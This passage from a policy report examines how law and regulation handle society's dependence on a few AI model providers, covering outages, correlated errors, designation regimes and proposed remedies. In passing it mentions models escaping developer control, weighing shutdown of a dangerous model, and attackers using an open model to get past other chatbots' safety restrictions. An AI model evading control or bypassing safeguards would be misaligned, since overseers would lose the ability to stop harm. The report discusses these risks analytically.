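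Even then, B would have to know how much capacity to prepare. A firm can open an account with B, name it as the backup in its plans and send it almost no requests until A fails.

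## Which existing laws apply, and where do they stop?

A bank that names a second AI provider as its backup can't make that provider keep spare computers in case the first one fails. No AI law in the EU, the UK or the United States requires the provider to do so either. Jonathan Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* sorts existing rules into two groups. Trustworthy-AI rules, such as the EU's AI Act, cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. Operational-resilience rules, which come mostly from financial regulation, cover whether a service keeps running when something it depends on fails.

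### A fair model with no replacement

Suppose a mortgage lender decides 400 applications a day with a scoring system built on one provider's model. The lender has tested the system for bias, documented how it works and trained staff to overturn bad decisions. The AI Act requires precautions like these because it treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

Then a foreign government orders the provider to withdraw the model. The lender laid off most of its underwriters two years ago, and those who remain can decide 40 applications a day. The other 360 applicants wait, and some lose the houses they were trying to buy, even though every decision the system made was fair.

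Conversely, a lender with a full team of underwriters and a backup model could get through the same week easily while unfairly marking down every applicant from one part of town.

| | Trustworthy-AI rules | Operational-resilience rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they apply to | The AI system | The service that depends on it |
| What counts as failure | Harm, bias or secrecy | Disruption beyond a tolerable limit |
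| How they treat suppliers | As sources of documents and assurances | As possible single points of failure |
| Examples | EU AI Act, the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, UK critical third parties regime |

Shelby points out that the resilience rules already cover AI at financial firms, as they cover any other technology that supports an important service. These rules have applied in full since 2025, but the AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027, under a deal EU lawmakers reached in May 2026. A lender that waits until 2027 to deal with all its AI obligations is therefore already late with some of them.

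The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. It also requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. But these duties apply to each system and its users separately, so a thousand lenders could each comply while all depending on the same model.

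### When does the AI Act treat a model as a systemic risk?

The AI Act has a class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception.

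The number of users counts only under the second route into the class, where the Commission can add a model because of its impact. The criteria include how many people and businesses have registered to use the model. The Commission presumes a large impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

This count could miss a lot of dependence. Suppose developers train a small model using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and three software companies build it into the records systems of half of Europe's hospitals. The model is below the computing threshold and has only three registered business users. The Commission could still classify it under the other criteria, but nothing would prompt it to consider them.

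Once a model is in the class, its provider has the same legal duties however many people use the model. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

### Is dependence one of the risks providers must assess?

Providers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks:

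- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The list does not include society's dependence on a model. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code mentions critical sectors and infrastructure among the things to consider, so a provider could choose to include dependence.

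Whether the Act obliges it to do so is debatable. The legal definition limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A provider could argue that an outage isn't specific to capable models, because a payroll program can also go down. A critic could reply that people rely on a model because it is capable, and that the definition also refers to a model's reach and to harm that spreads through the products built on it. The Act's preamble also mentions disruptions of critical sectors. The critic's argument seems stronger for wrong answers, which come from the model itself, than for a power failure at its computing centre.

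The incident rules have a similar limit. Signatories must report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a death within ten days, if their model was involved. An outage like those of September 2026, which ended within hours, would not normally qualify unless someone was seriously harmed. The Act does not require a provider to keep a model available, hold spare capacity or give customers a minimum notice before retiring it.

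The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. This could be the right decision for a dangerous model, but it would have the same effect on customers as the US order of June 2026. The Act doesn't require anyone to prepare customers for such a decision.

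### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

Financial regulators assume that suppliers will sometimes fail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services. Before a firm hands an important function to a supplier, it must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace, and it must have a plan for leaving.

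DORA also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets designate a supplier as critical to the whole sector. They consider:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services
- how important the firms that depend on it are
- how far firms rely on it for critical functions, including through subcontractors
- how difficult it would be to replace

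These criteria are close to the criticality and substitutability that the AI Security Institute asked about. Including subcontractors also matters, because banks often use a model through another company's software.

After designation, one of the authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a supplier with annual revenue of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. The overseer cannot order the supplier to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the supplier, but this would again cause an interruption.

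The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It has 19 suppliers, according to *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Critical third parties in the UK

In the UK, a critical third party is an outside supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates these suppliers, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The three regulators can then make rules for the supplier, gather information and punish breaches, as the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains.

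The regime took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers for the first 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage that affected numerous financial firms as evidence of how much the sector depends on a few suppliers.

| Designated | Suppliers |
| --- | --- |
| July 2026 | Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Oracle |
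| November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the July names, and Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* lists the November names. The Treasury designated particular legal entities within these groups. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

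Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, so the regime may already cover some of the supply. But regulators oversee only services whose failure could threaten the financial system. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon may be using a service they oversee, but a bank that buys it directly from Anthropic is not.

### What would designating an AI provider achieve?

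The rules for designated suppliers cover supply chain risks, software changes, incident response and the orderly end of a service. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had both been designated as critical third parties in September 2026, regulators could have required each to explain what it depended on. Regulators could have established whether Claude and Grok failed because they shared a computing centre, which the companies never said publicly. A bank that used Grok as its backup for Claude might have learned before the outage that both depended on the same centre, if they did.

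Designation would have helped much less in June, because British regulators can't overrule an order from Washington. At most, they could have checked beforehand that Anthropic had a plan for ending service to its customers in an orderly way, and such a plan would have been hard to carry out in 90 minutes.

Designation also wouldn't make a model's answers better. The Treasury told MPs in a letter, quoted by HSF Kramer, that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service. Financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers, so a bank couldn't excuse the lack of a fallback by saying that regulators oversee its provider.

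The regulators are collecting views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### The argument over whether to designate one

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and that the Bank of England and the FCA run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI.

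Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the accusation. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), lists the Bank's work on the subject, including a group studying dependence on outside model providers. It also confirms that an AI supplier could become a critical third party if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The Bank agreed that stress tests were valuable and said it was adding AI scenarios to its existing exercises.

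The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, told Computer Weekly she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". She was more patient after the July designations, saying only that there "may come a time" to consider AI firms.

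Much of the disagreement is about whether losing a model could by itself threaten the financial system. In April, Breeden reported that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. On that evidence, designating the cloud companies first was sensible, because banks already relied on them to run essential systems.

Evidence since then has given the committee's view more support. A survey by the Bank and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This weakens the argument that outside AI is confined to minor tasks, but it can't settle the matter because it doesn't show how many of those systems run on the same few models, or how quickly firms could replace them.

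Designation is also slow. HM Treasury (2024) expects to take about six months to decide on each recommendation from the regulators, so an AI provider recommended in December 2026 would probably come under oversight in mid-2027.

The joint statement that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued in May 2026 was mainly about cyberattacks. It warned that the most advanced models could already carry them out better than a skilled human, and told firms to fix weaknesses faster, monitor their suppliers and practise recovery. Shelby notes that it added no new rules. A bank that followed it would be better prepared for criminals who use AI, and perhaps for the loss of a supplier, but the statement made no one responsible for planning for the disappearance of a widely used model.

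### Hospitals, power stations and other essential services

Other essential services come mainly under cybersecurity law. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to plan for continuity and manage risks from their suppliers. It also regulates cloud companies and data centres but has no category for AI model providers.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would go further. It would let regulators designate a "critical supplier" to essential services outside finance if an incident in the supplier's systems could significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. An AI provider might meet that test, but it would also have to supply the essential service directly. If a hospital buys its software from a company that rents a model, the regulator could designate the software company but could not designate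 the model's provider on the basis of that contract.

The bill also focuses on incidents that affect computer systems, but a provider may cause just as much disruption by retiring a model, going bankrupt or obeying a government order, without any of its systems malfunctioning.

### The United States and South Korea

In the US, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, as if the bank were doing the work itself. This could let them examine some AI suppliers. But the power covers services to individual banks, and the US has no equivalent of the British process for designating technology suppliers that a whole sector depends on.

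California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers in any sector to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of deaths or damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. An ordinary outage is not one of these causes, however many people it affects.

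The federal government has more power over supply than these laws suggest, but uses it for other purposes. Export controls let it cut off Fable 5. The Defense Production Act lets it require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other customers' orders. In a severe shortage of computing power, that could keep a military model running but prolong a hospital's outage.

South Korea has something closer to a continuity rule for popular online services. In October 2022, a fire at a data centre cut off KakaoTalk, the messaging app most of the country uses, and Kakao needed more than five days to restore all its services. The country then extended its disaster-management rules to large data centres and to online services with at least 10 million daily users or 2% of the country's internet traffic. Their operators must prepare for disasters, for instance by keeping duplicate servers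 in separate places.

A chatbot with enough Korean users would probably fall under these rules, which are unusual because they apply based on how many people use a service, whatever sector those people work in. They would be less useful for a model built into other companies' products, since its users may never visit the provider's own service. They also don't address wrong answers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but like the EU's Act, it is not aimed at keeping models available.

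### What competition law can do

Three companies receive nearly all enterprise spending on model APIs. Competition law in the EU, the UK and the US allows a company to hold a large market share by selling a better product. Authorities can act when a dominant company abuses its position, when rivals collude or when a merger would harm competition.

Those powers can preserve alternatives. An authority could block a merger between two leading developers, or stop a cloud company from making its customers use its own model. Investments short of a full takeover are harder for authorities to review. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

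A dominant provider that cut off a customer without a good reason might also break the law. A government order would normally count as a good reason, and so might a shortage of computers. Court cases take years, which is too slow to help a hospital that has lost its model and needs another the same day.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch suppliers. They can give two months' notice and normally complete the move within another 30 days, and from January 2027 suppliers can't charge for switching. Many model APIs probably count as cloud services under the Act. But the Act doesn't shorten the time it takes to test a replacement.

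More competition wouldn't necessarily make failures independent, since rivals can still share training data or a computing centre. Competition law may also discourage some useful planning. Rival providers would need legal advice before agreeing to share spare capacity in an emergency, or to divide up each other's customers left without service, because such an agreement could look like a cartel.

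### What falls between the authorities

The most developed rules cover finance, where a failure can be very expensive but a regulator already keeps watch. Doctors' surgeries have much less protection. If software that sorts patients' messages counts as a medical device, its maker must show that it is safe. No comparable rules require anyone to check whether every surgery in a region uses the same model, or whether their receptionists could cope if they all lost it at once.

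Indirect dependence is hard to detect even in finance. From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms will have to report more about their outside suppliers and about serious incidents, and HSF Kramer expects the reports to help regulators decide which suppliers to designate next. But a firm can report only what it knows, so a model hidden inside software it bought may be missing from the regulators' records too.

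Existing law deals with shared errors least well. Suppose five banks use models from five providers, and all five models underrate the same kind of loan risk. No service has gone down, no supplier dominates, and each bank has tested its own model and found it about as accurate as any other. Supervisors can tell a bank to hold more capital or improve its model, but first they have to notice the pattern. Breeden wrote that the Bank of England is working with authorities abroad to simulate when AI trading agents start to behave alike. This work is still research, and no law yet limits how similar banks' models may be.

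Even a regulator that watches its own sector closely could miss how much depends on one model across all sectors. Suppose one model supports 15% of critical services in each of six sectors, and each sector's regulator starts to worry at 25%. All six regulators would conclude that their sector was reasonably safe. If the model failed, 15% of critical services in each sector would fail on the same day, and those services might depend on one another. A hospital could lose its message sorting, its pharmacy supplier its ordering system, and the local ambulance service its call summaries, all at the same time.

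The EU's AI Office knows a lot about the most advanced models, but it doesn't keep a record of which services rely on them. Financial authorities have begun to compile such a record for banks. The UK's AI Security Institute studies the risks of AI across society, but it has no legal power to make companies provide the information a full record would need.

This kind of dependence has also received little attention in the debate about new AI law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) set out ten gaps in the UK's rules, including access to models for testing, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous AI. None of the ten headings is about what happens to people who rely on a model that is stopped under such a power.

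## What new rules have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Most proposals are modeled on rules in banking, electricity supply or military purchasing, where governments already regulate suppliers that people can't easily do without. Few have been drafted as laws, so there are few official estimates of their cost.

### Treating the largest providers like the largest banks

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek suggest in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that regulators adapt the rules for systemically important banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter rules for banks whose collapse could bring down others. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists about 30 such banks each year. Regulators score banks on their size, complexity, foreign business, links to other banks and how hard they would be to replace. Banks on the list must hold more capital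 and plan for their own failure.

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which the bank doesn't have to repay. Suppose a bank has lent £100 billion, using £90 billion from depositors and £10 billion from shareholders. If £6 billion of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors can still get all their money back. If the shareholders had put in only £3 billion, the same loss would leave the depositors £3 billion short.

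| What protects a large bank's customers | Possible counterpart for an AI provider |
| --- | --- |
| Capital that absorbs losses | None. Money can compensate customers but can't answer their requests |
| A plan for closing the bank while payments continue | A plan for another company to take over the model and its computers |
| Stress tests of a severe recession | Stress tests of a week without the model |
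| Published accounts and risk figures | Published test results and safety precautions |
| Emergency loans from the central bank | None. No authority has a reserve of AI chips to lend |

Vipra and Korinek suggest that, instead of holding capital as banks do, developers invest in safety research in proportion to the risk. This might make failures rarer, but it wouldn't reduce the harm when one happens. Past research spending does nothing for a hospital during an outage, unlike a bank's capital, which still helps after loans have gone bad.

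Spare computing power would be a closer substitute. Suppose Anthropic handles 55 of every 100 business requests, in line with its estimated share of spending, and its rivals handle 45. If every provider had to keep a fifth more capacity than it normally uses, the rivals could take on 9 of the 55 requests after an Anthropic failure, or about one in six. That might be enough for the urgent requests, if someone had decided in advance which those were. Customers would have to pay for the idle computers. If computing makes up half of a provider's costs, prices would rise by about 10%.

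The best objection to bank-style rules is that they could entrench the companies they cover. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that complying with regulation costs large and small companies similar amounts. A bill of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a provider that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Vipra and Korinek also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies with a lot of money at stake persuade regulators to write rules that suit them. And customers might assume that the government would rescue any provider on the list, which would make them less likely to try a smaller one.

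Bank regulators partly address this by tying a bank's extra capital requirement to a score for its importance to the financial system. The requirement rises from 1% to 3.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and small banks face no extra requirement. Duties on AI providers could rise in the same way, preferably with the number of critical tasks their models support rather than with revenue, which is a poor guide to that number.

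### Finding out who depends on which model

Regulators mostly lack the information they would need to rank providers like this. The AI Security Institute listed what was missing for law and medicine, and said the same gaps existed in most critical infrastructure. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators that would fill some of these gaps, but only for finance.

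| Missing, according to the AI Security Institute | Closest FSB indicator | What would still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ways to monitor use | How many firms use each widely used model | Use outside finance |
| Standard measures of appropriate reliance | How far firms let AI make decisions automatically | Whether staff notice wrong answers |
| Indicators of how a whole sector depends on AI | Critical services per provider, and the time needed to switch | Links that firms don't know about |
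| Scenarios with numbers | None available yet | Almost everything |

The FSB's indicators cover dependence on suppliers much better than they cover errors. A bank can list its providers, but it needs an experiment to find out whether its staff would catch a bad answer.

Regulators have been slow to collect even the simpler figures. The FSB surveyed financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that fewer than half gathered data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Their surveys rarely included the AI providers. Definitions also differ. If two banks each buy a model and modify it, one may record it as a supplier's model and the other as its own.

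A compulsory register of critical AI services would make firms' answers comparable, but firms would often repeat what their suppliers had told them. In the survey of UK financial firms that Wraight reports, 24% said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for the systems they built. For bought systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

The same survey suggests two ways to keep the cost down. Firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, so a register of just those would be about a fourteenth the size of a full one. The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer, so a regulator could learn a lot from a few large firms before collecting data from small ones. It would still have to check the small firms eventually, because fifty small lenders with one system each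 may all have bought the same one.

Regular usage reports from providers would supply information that firms can't. A provider could report how many requests come from software companies that serve hospitals, and those companies could add how many hospitals they serve. The FSB only encourages authorities to talk to AI companies. Compulsory reports would expose commercial secrets to the regulator, and a full list of which hospitals depend on which model would be valuable to an attacker. Publishing only totals for each sector would reduce the risk of attackers getting this information, but the regulator would still have to protect the list.

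Sector-wide stress tests could reveal problems that no register shows. The Treasury Committee wants them for market shocks, but a test of dependence on one provider could be quite simple. The regulator would ask every firm what it would do if that provider were unavailable for five days. If ten firms named the same backup, the regulator could ask the backup provider whether it could serve them all. No firm could find that out from its own drill.

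Britain already has some scenarios to build on. Breeden points to two severe but plausible ones from an industry taskforce that the Bank of England supports. Both describe attackers who use AI, however, which is a different problem from a bank losing a model it relies on.

Shared errors are harder to test for, and the FSB says no stress-test results are available for correlated behaviour among AI models. Regulators could send the same thousand invented loan applications to every bank's model and count how often all the models make errors on the same applicant. This would be fairly cheap, but it would find only the kinds of error that its designers had thought to test for.

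For now, the FSB relies on persuasion. In October 2026, it published 12 sound practices for financial firms (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). According to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, the FSB used an earlier draft to ask firms to manage concentration and continuity risks in the AI they buy, and did not intend the draft as an international standard.

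### Notice, portability and rescue

Vipra and Korinek think the leading AI providers may need duties like those of electricity companies, which can't simply stop supplying a town. Governments could require the providers to minimise and report outages, treat similar customers alike, and hold a licence that they would lose for serious failures.

A minimum notice period before a provider withdraws or substantially changes a model would fit with these duties. It would help with planned retirements, where customers mainly need time to test the replacement. The provider would bear the cost of keeping old models running. A provider that releases a new model every three months would be running five models at once if it had to keep each old one for a year after replacing it, and two if it had to keep each for three months. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a substantial change, because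 providers adjust their models constantly, and some adjustments fix security flaws that should not be left open for a year.

Portability rules would make it easier to switch AI providers. Vipra and Korinek's example is Open Banking, a British policy that requires the largest banks to share a customer's account data with other companies through a standard connection when the customer asks. They add that no likely market leader should control the connection. Similar rules could require AI providers to hand over a customer's stored conversations, instructions and training examples in a standard format. That would save some work. But unlike a bank statement, which means the same thing at any bank, instructions can produce different answers from a different model, so firms would still have to do the testing, which is most of the effort.

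Neither rule helps much if the provider runs out of money. British energy law has a procedure for keeping an insolvent supplier running. When Bulb, a supplier with about 1.5 million customers, collapsed in November 2021, a court appointed administrators who used government funding to keep the gas and electricity flowing until a rival took over 13 months later. Administrators could do the same for an AI provider if the government paid for the computers and enough of the engineers stayed.

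A cheaper arrangement is escrow, in which a trusted third party holds a copy of the model and releases it to customers or a new operator if the provider fails. Businesses have long used escrow for ordinary software. With a leading AI model, the third party would also need access to a large number of chips to run the copy in an emergency. It would also have to protect the copy from criminals and foreign governments, who would want to steal it.

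### What if the model that must keep running is dangerous?

A guarantee that a model will stay available conflicts with the power to switch it off. If a government discovers that a model is helping people build weapons or is escaping its developer's control, a year's notice before shutting it down would be far too long. But if hospitals depend on the model, switching it off will also hurt people.

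A simple calculation shows how dependence affects that decision. Let p be the probability that the model really is dangerous. Shutting it down saves lives on average if:

p > deaths caused by the shutdown / deaths a dangerous model would cause

Suppose shutting down a model would cause 20 deaths in hospitals that can't cope without it, and leaving it running would cause 1,000 if it is dangerous. Officials should then shut it down if they think the probability of danger is above 2%. If the hospitals had fallbacks that cut the deaths from a shutdown to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Spending on fallbacks therefore makes it easier to stop a dangerous model, whereas a legal guarantee that the model will keep running makes it harder.

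This is a good reason to guarantee the service rather than the model. A law could require hospitals to keep sorting urgent messages, with another model, older software or people, while leaving the government free to withdraw any particular model. Hospitals would bear more of the cost because they would have to maintain the fallback, and some would need public money to do it.

Regulators could also shut a model down in stages, much as the US government restored access to Anthropic's models in stages after the June 2026 suspension. A law could require that an older version be kept ready, or allow critical users to stay connected under supervision for a few days. But an older version may have the same flaw, and a few days may be too long if the danger is spreading.

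Without such arrangements, a provider would have an incentive to sign up as many hospitals and power companies as it could, because no government would then dare to shut it down. Governments had the same problem with the largest banks in 2008.

### Limiting how much one model may do

A more drastic approach is to prevent the dependence from forming. In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman proposed that the law stop any one company or its algorithms from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. They doubted that this would be enough, because rival companies often train their algorithms on the same data.

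The main recommendation was to add randomness. Suppose two screening models are equally accurate, but only one of them rejects a certain qualified applicant. If ten employers use that model, all ten reject the applicant. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all ten reject the applicant falls to about 0.1%. The employers lose almost nothing, but when the number of jobs is fixed, another applicant misses out instead.

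Hedden and Raghavan reject the argument from exclusion. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every hiring decision comes from a single ranking. With twenty algorithms, an inspector has to examine each one and how they interact.

A limit on market share could also push people onto worse models. Suppose a country's hospitals produce 100,000 AI-written notes a day, and the best model makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. If the law moves half the notes to a second model that makes serious mistakes in 2%, the daily total rises from 1,000 to 1,500, but a fault in either model reaches only half the notes. That protection could be worth the 500 extra mistakes every day if a national failure on one day would overwhelm the hospitals.

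Spreading use over more developers could also make safety supervision harder. Vipra and Korinek report the view among safety researchers that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. They also describe how programmers used one of Meta's published models to design attacks that got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. But they add that concentration could also reduce safety, because a few rich companies could develop dangerous abilities faster than many poor ones.

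Governments could encourage variety through their own purchasing without forcing anyone else to change. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) cites as a precedent the Pentagon's requirement, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two factories be able to make each critical computer chip. Agencies would similarly buy models from several companies, run them on different makes of chip and compare the models' answers before important decisions. The requirements would be strictest for national security, the courts and essential infrastructure.

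The analogy works better for outages than for errors. The second factory was useful because it made the same chip as the first, so the military could use either one's chips. Two AI models that were as interchangeable would probably make many of the same mistakes, and two that were different enough to catch each other's mistakes would be harder to swap. In an imagined crisis that prue describes, models from several companies all mistake minor military exercises for preparations for war because they learned from much the same diplomatic texts, so buying from more companies would not have helped.

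Vipra and Korinek regard breaking up the largest companies as a last resort, and cite the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T. They suggest dividing companies by function, for instance by barring investors in leading AI developers from also investing in computing power or search engines. This could stop a cloud company from favouring its own model. But it would not create more models, and separate developers could still rent space in the same computing centre.

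They also raise the question of whether foundation models should be banned from some critical systems. The case for a ban is easy to make for a few systems, such as nuclear weapons controls, because a failure would be so terrible that no gain in efficiency could justify the risk. It is much harder to make for ambulance services, where a model that directs crews to the right address faster could save lives every day. A ban would also be difficult to enforce if staff could consult a chatbot on their phones. For services like these, it would make more sense to allow the model and require regular practice without it.

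### Public and national models

The June 2026 suspension strengthened an older demand that countries should have AI models no foreign government can switch off. One example of what a country can build is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Anyone can download, inspect and run it.

A model like that is useful as a fallback even if it is weaker than the leading ones, since a hospital that has lost its usual model only needs something adequate for a few weeks. But the government has to keep paying to update it, because a model that was good enough in 2025 may be inadequate by 2027, and to keep computers available to run it in an emergency. Most countries would also have to buy the chips from American companies, so a US export order could still stop them from expanding or replacing the equipment.

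The trade body techUK argues that control and choice matter more than ownership. "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", it says in a report that Wraight quotes. Technology suppliers have an interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable for most risks. A bank that can move between several foreign providers, and has practised doing so, is safer than one that depends on a single British model. Mary Mesaglio of the consultancy Gartner told Computer Weekly that organisations should design their systems to work with any model where they can. That still leaves them exposed to an order covering every American model, which is the risk a national or downloaded model is best suited to address.

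National models may do less to prevent wrong answers. A public laboratory that trains its model on the same web pages as everyone else, or on the outputs of a leading American model, will probably reproduce many of the same errors. Training on material that commercial developers don't have, such as a national health service's records, could make the model differ more from the others, if patients and the law allowed it.

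Suppose a hospital's main model makes a serious mistake in 2% of notes. A rival commercial model has the same error rate and catches 30% of the main model's mistakes. A national model trained on different records makes serious mistakes in 6% of notes but catches 70% of the main model's. Switching to the national model in an outage would triple the mistakes. Using it every day to check the main model would catch more than twice as many mistakes as using the commercial rival, although staff would also have to deal with more false alarms. A government that paid for a national model only as an emergency replacement would miss much of its value.

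If the government instead required every public service to use the national model, it would create a new monoculture built on a weaker model, and those services would still need a fallback.
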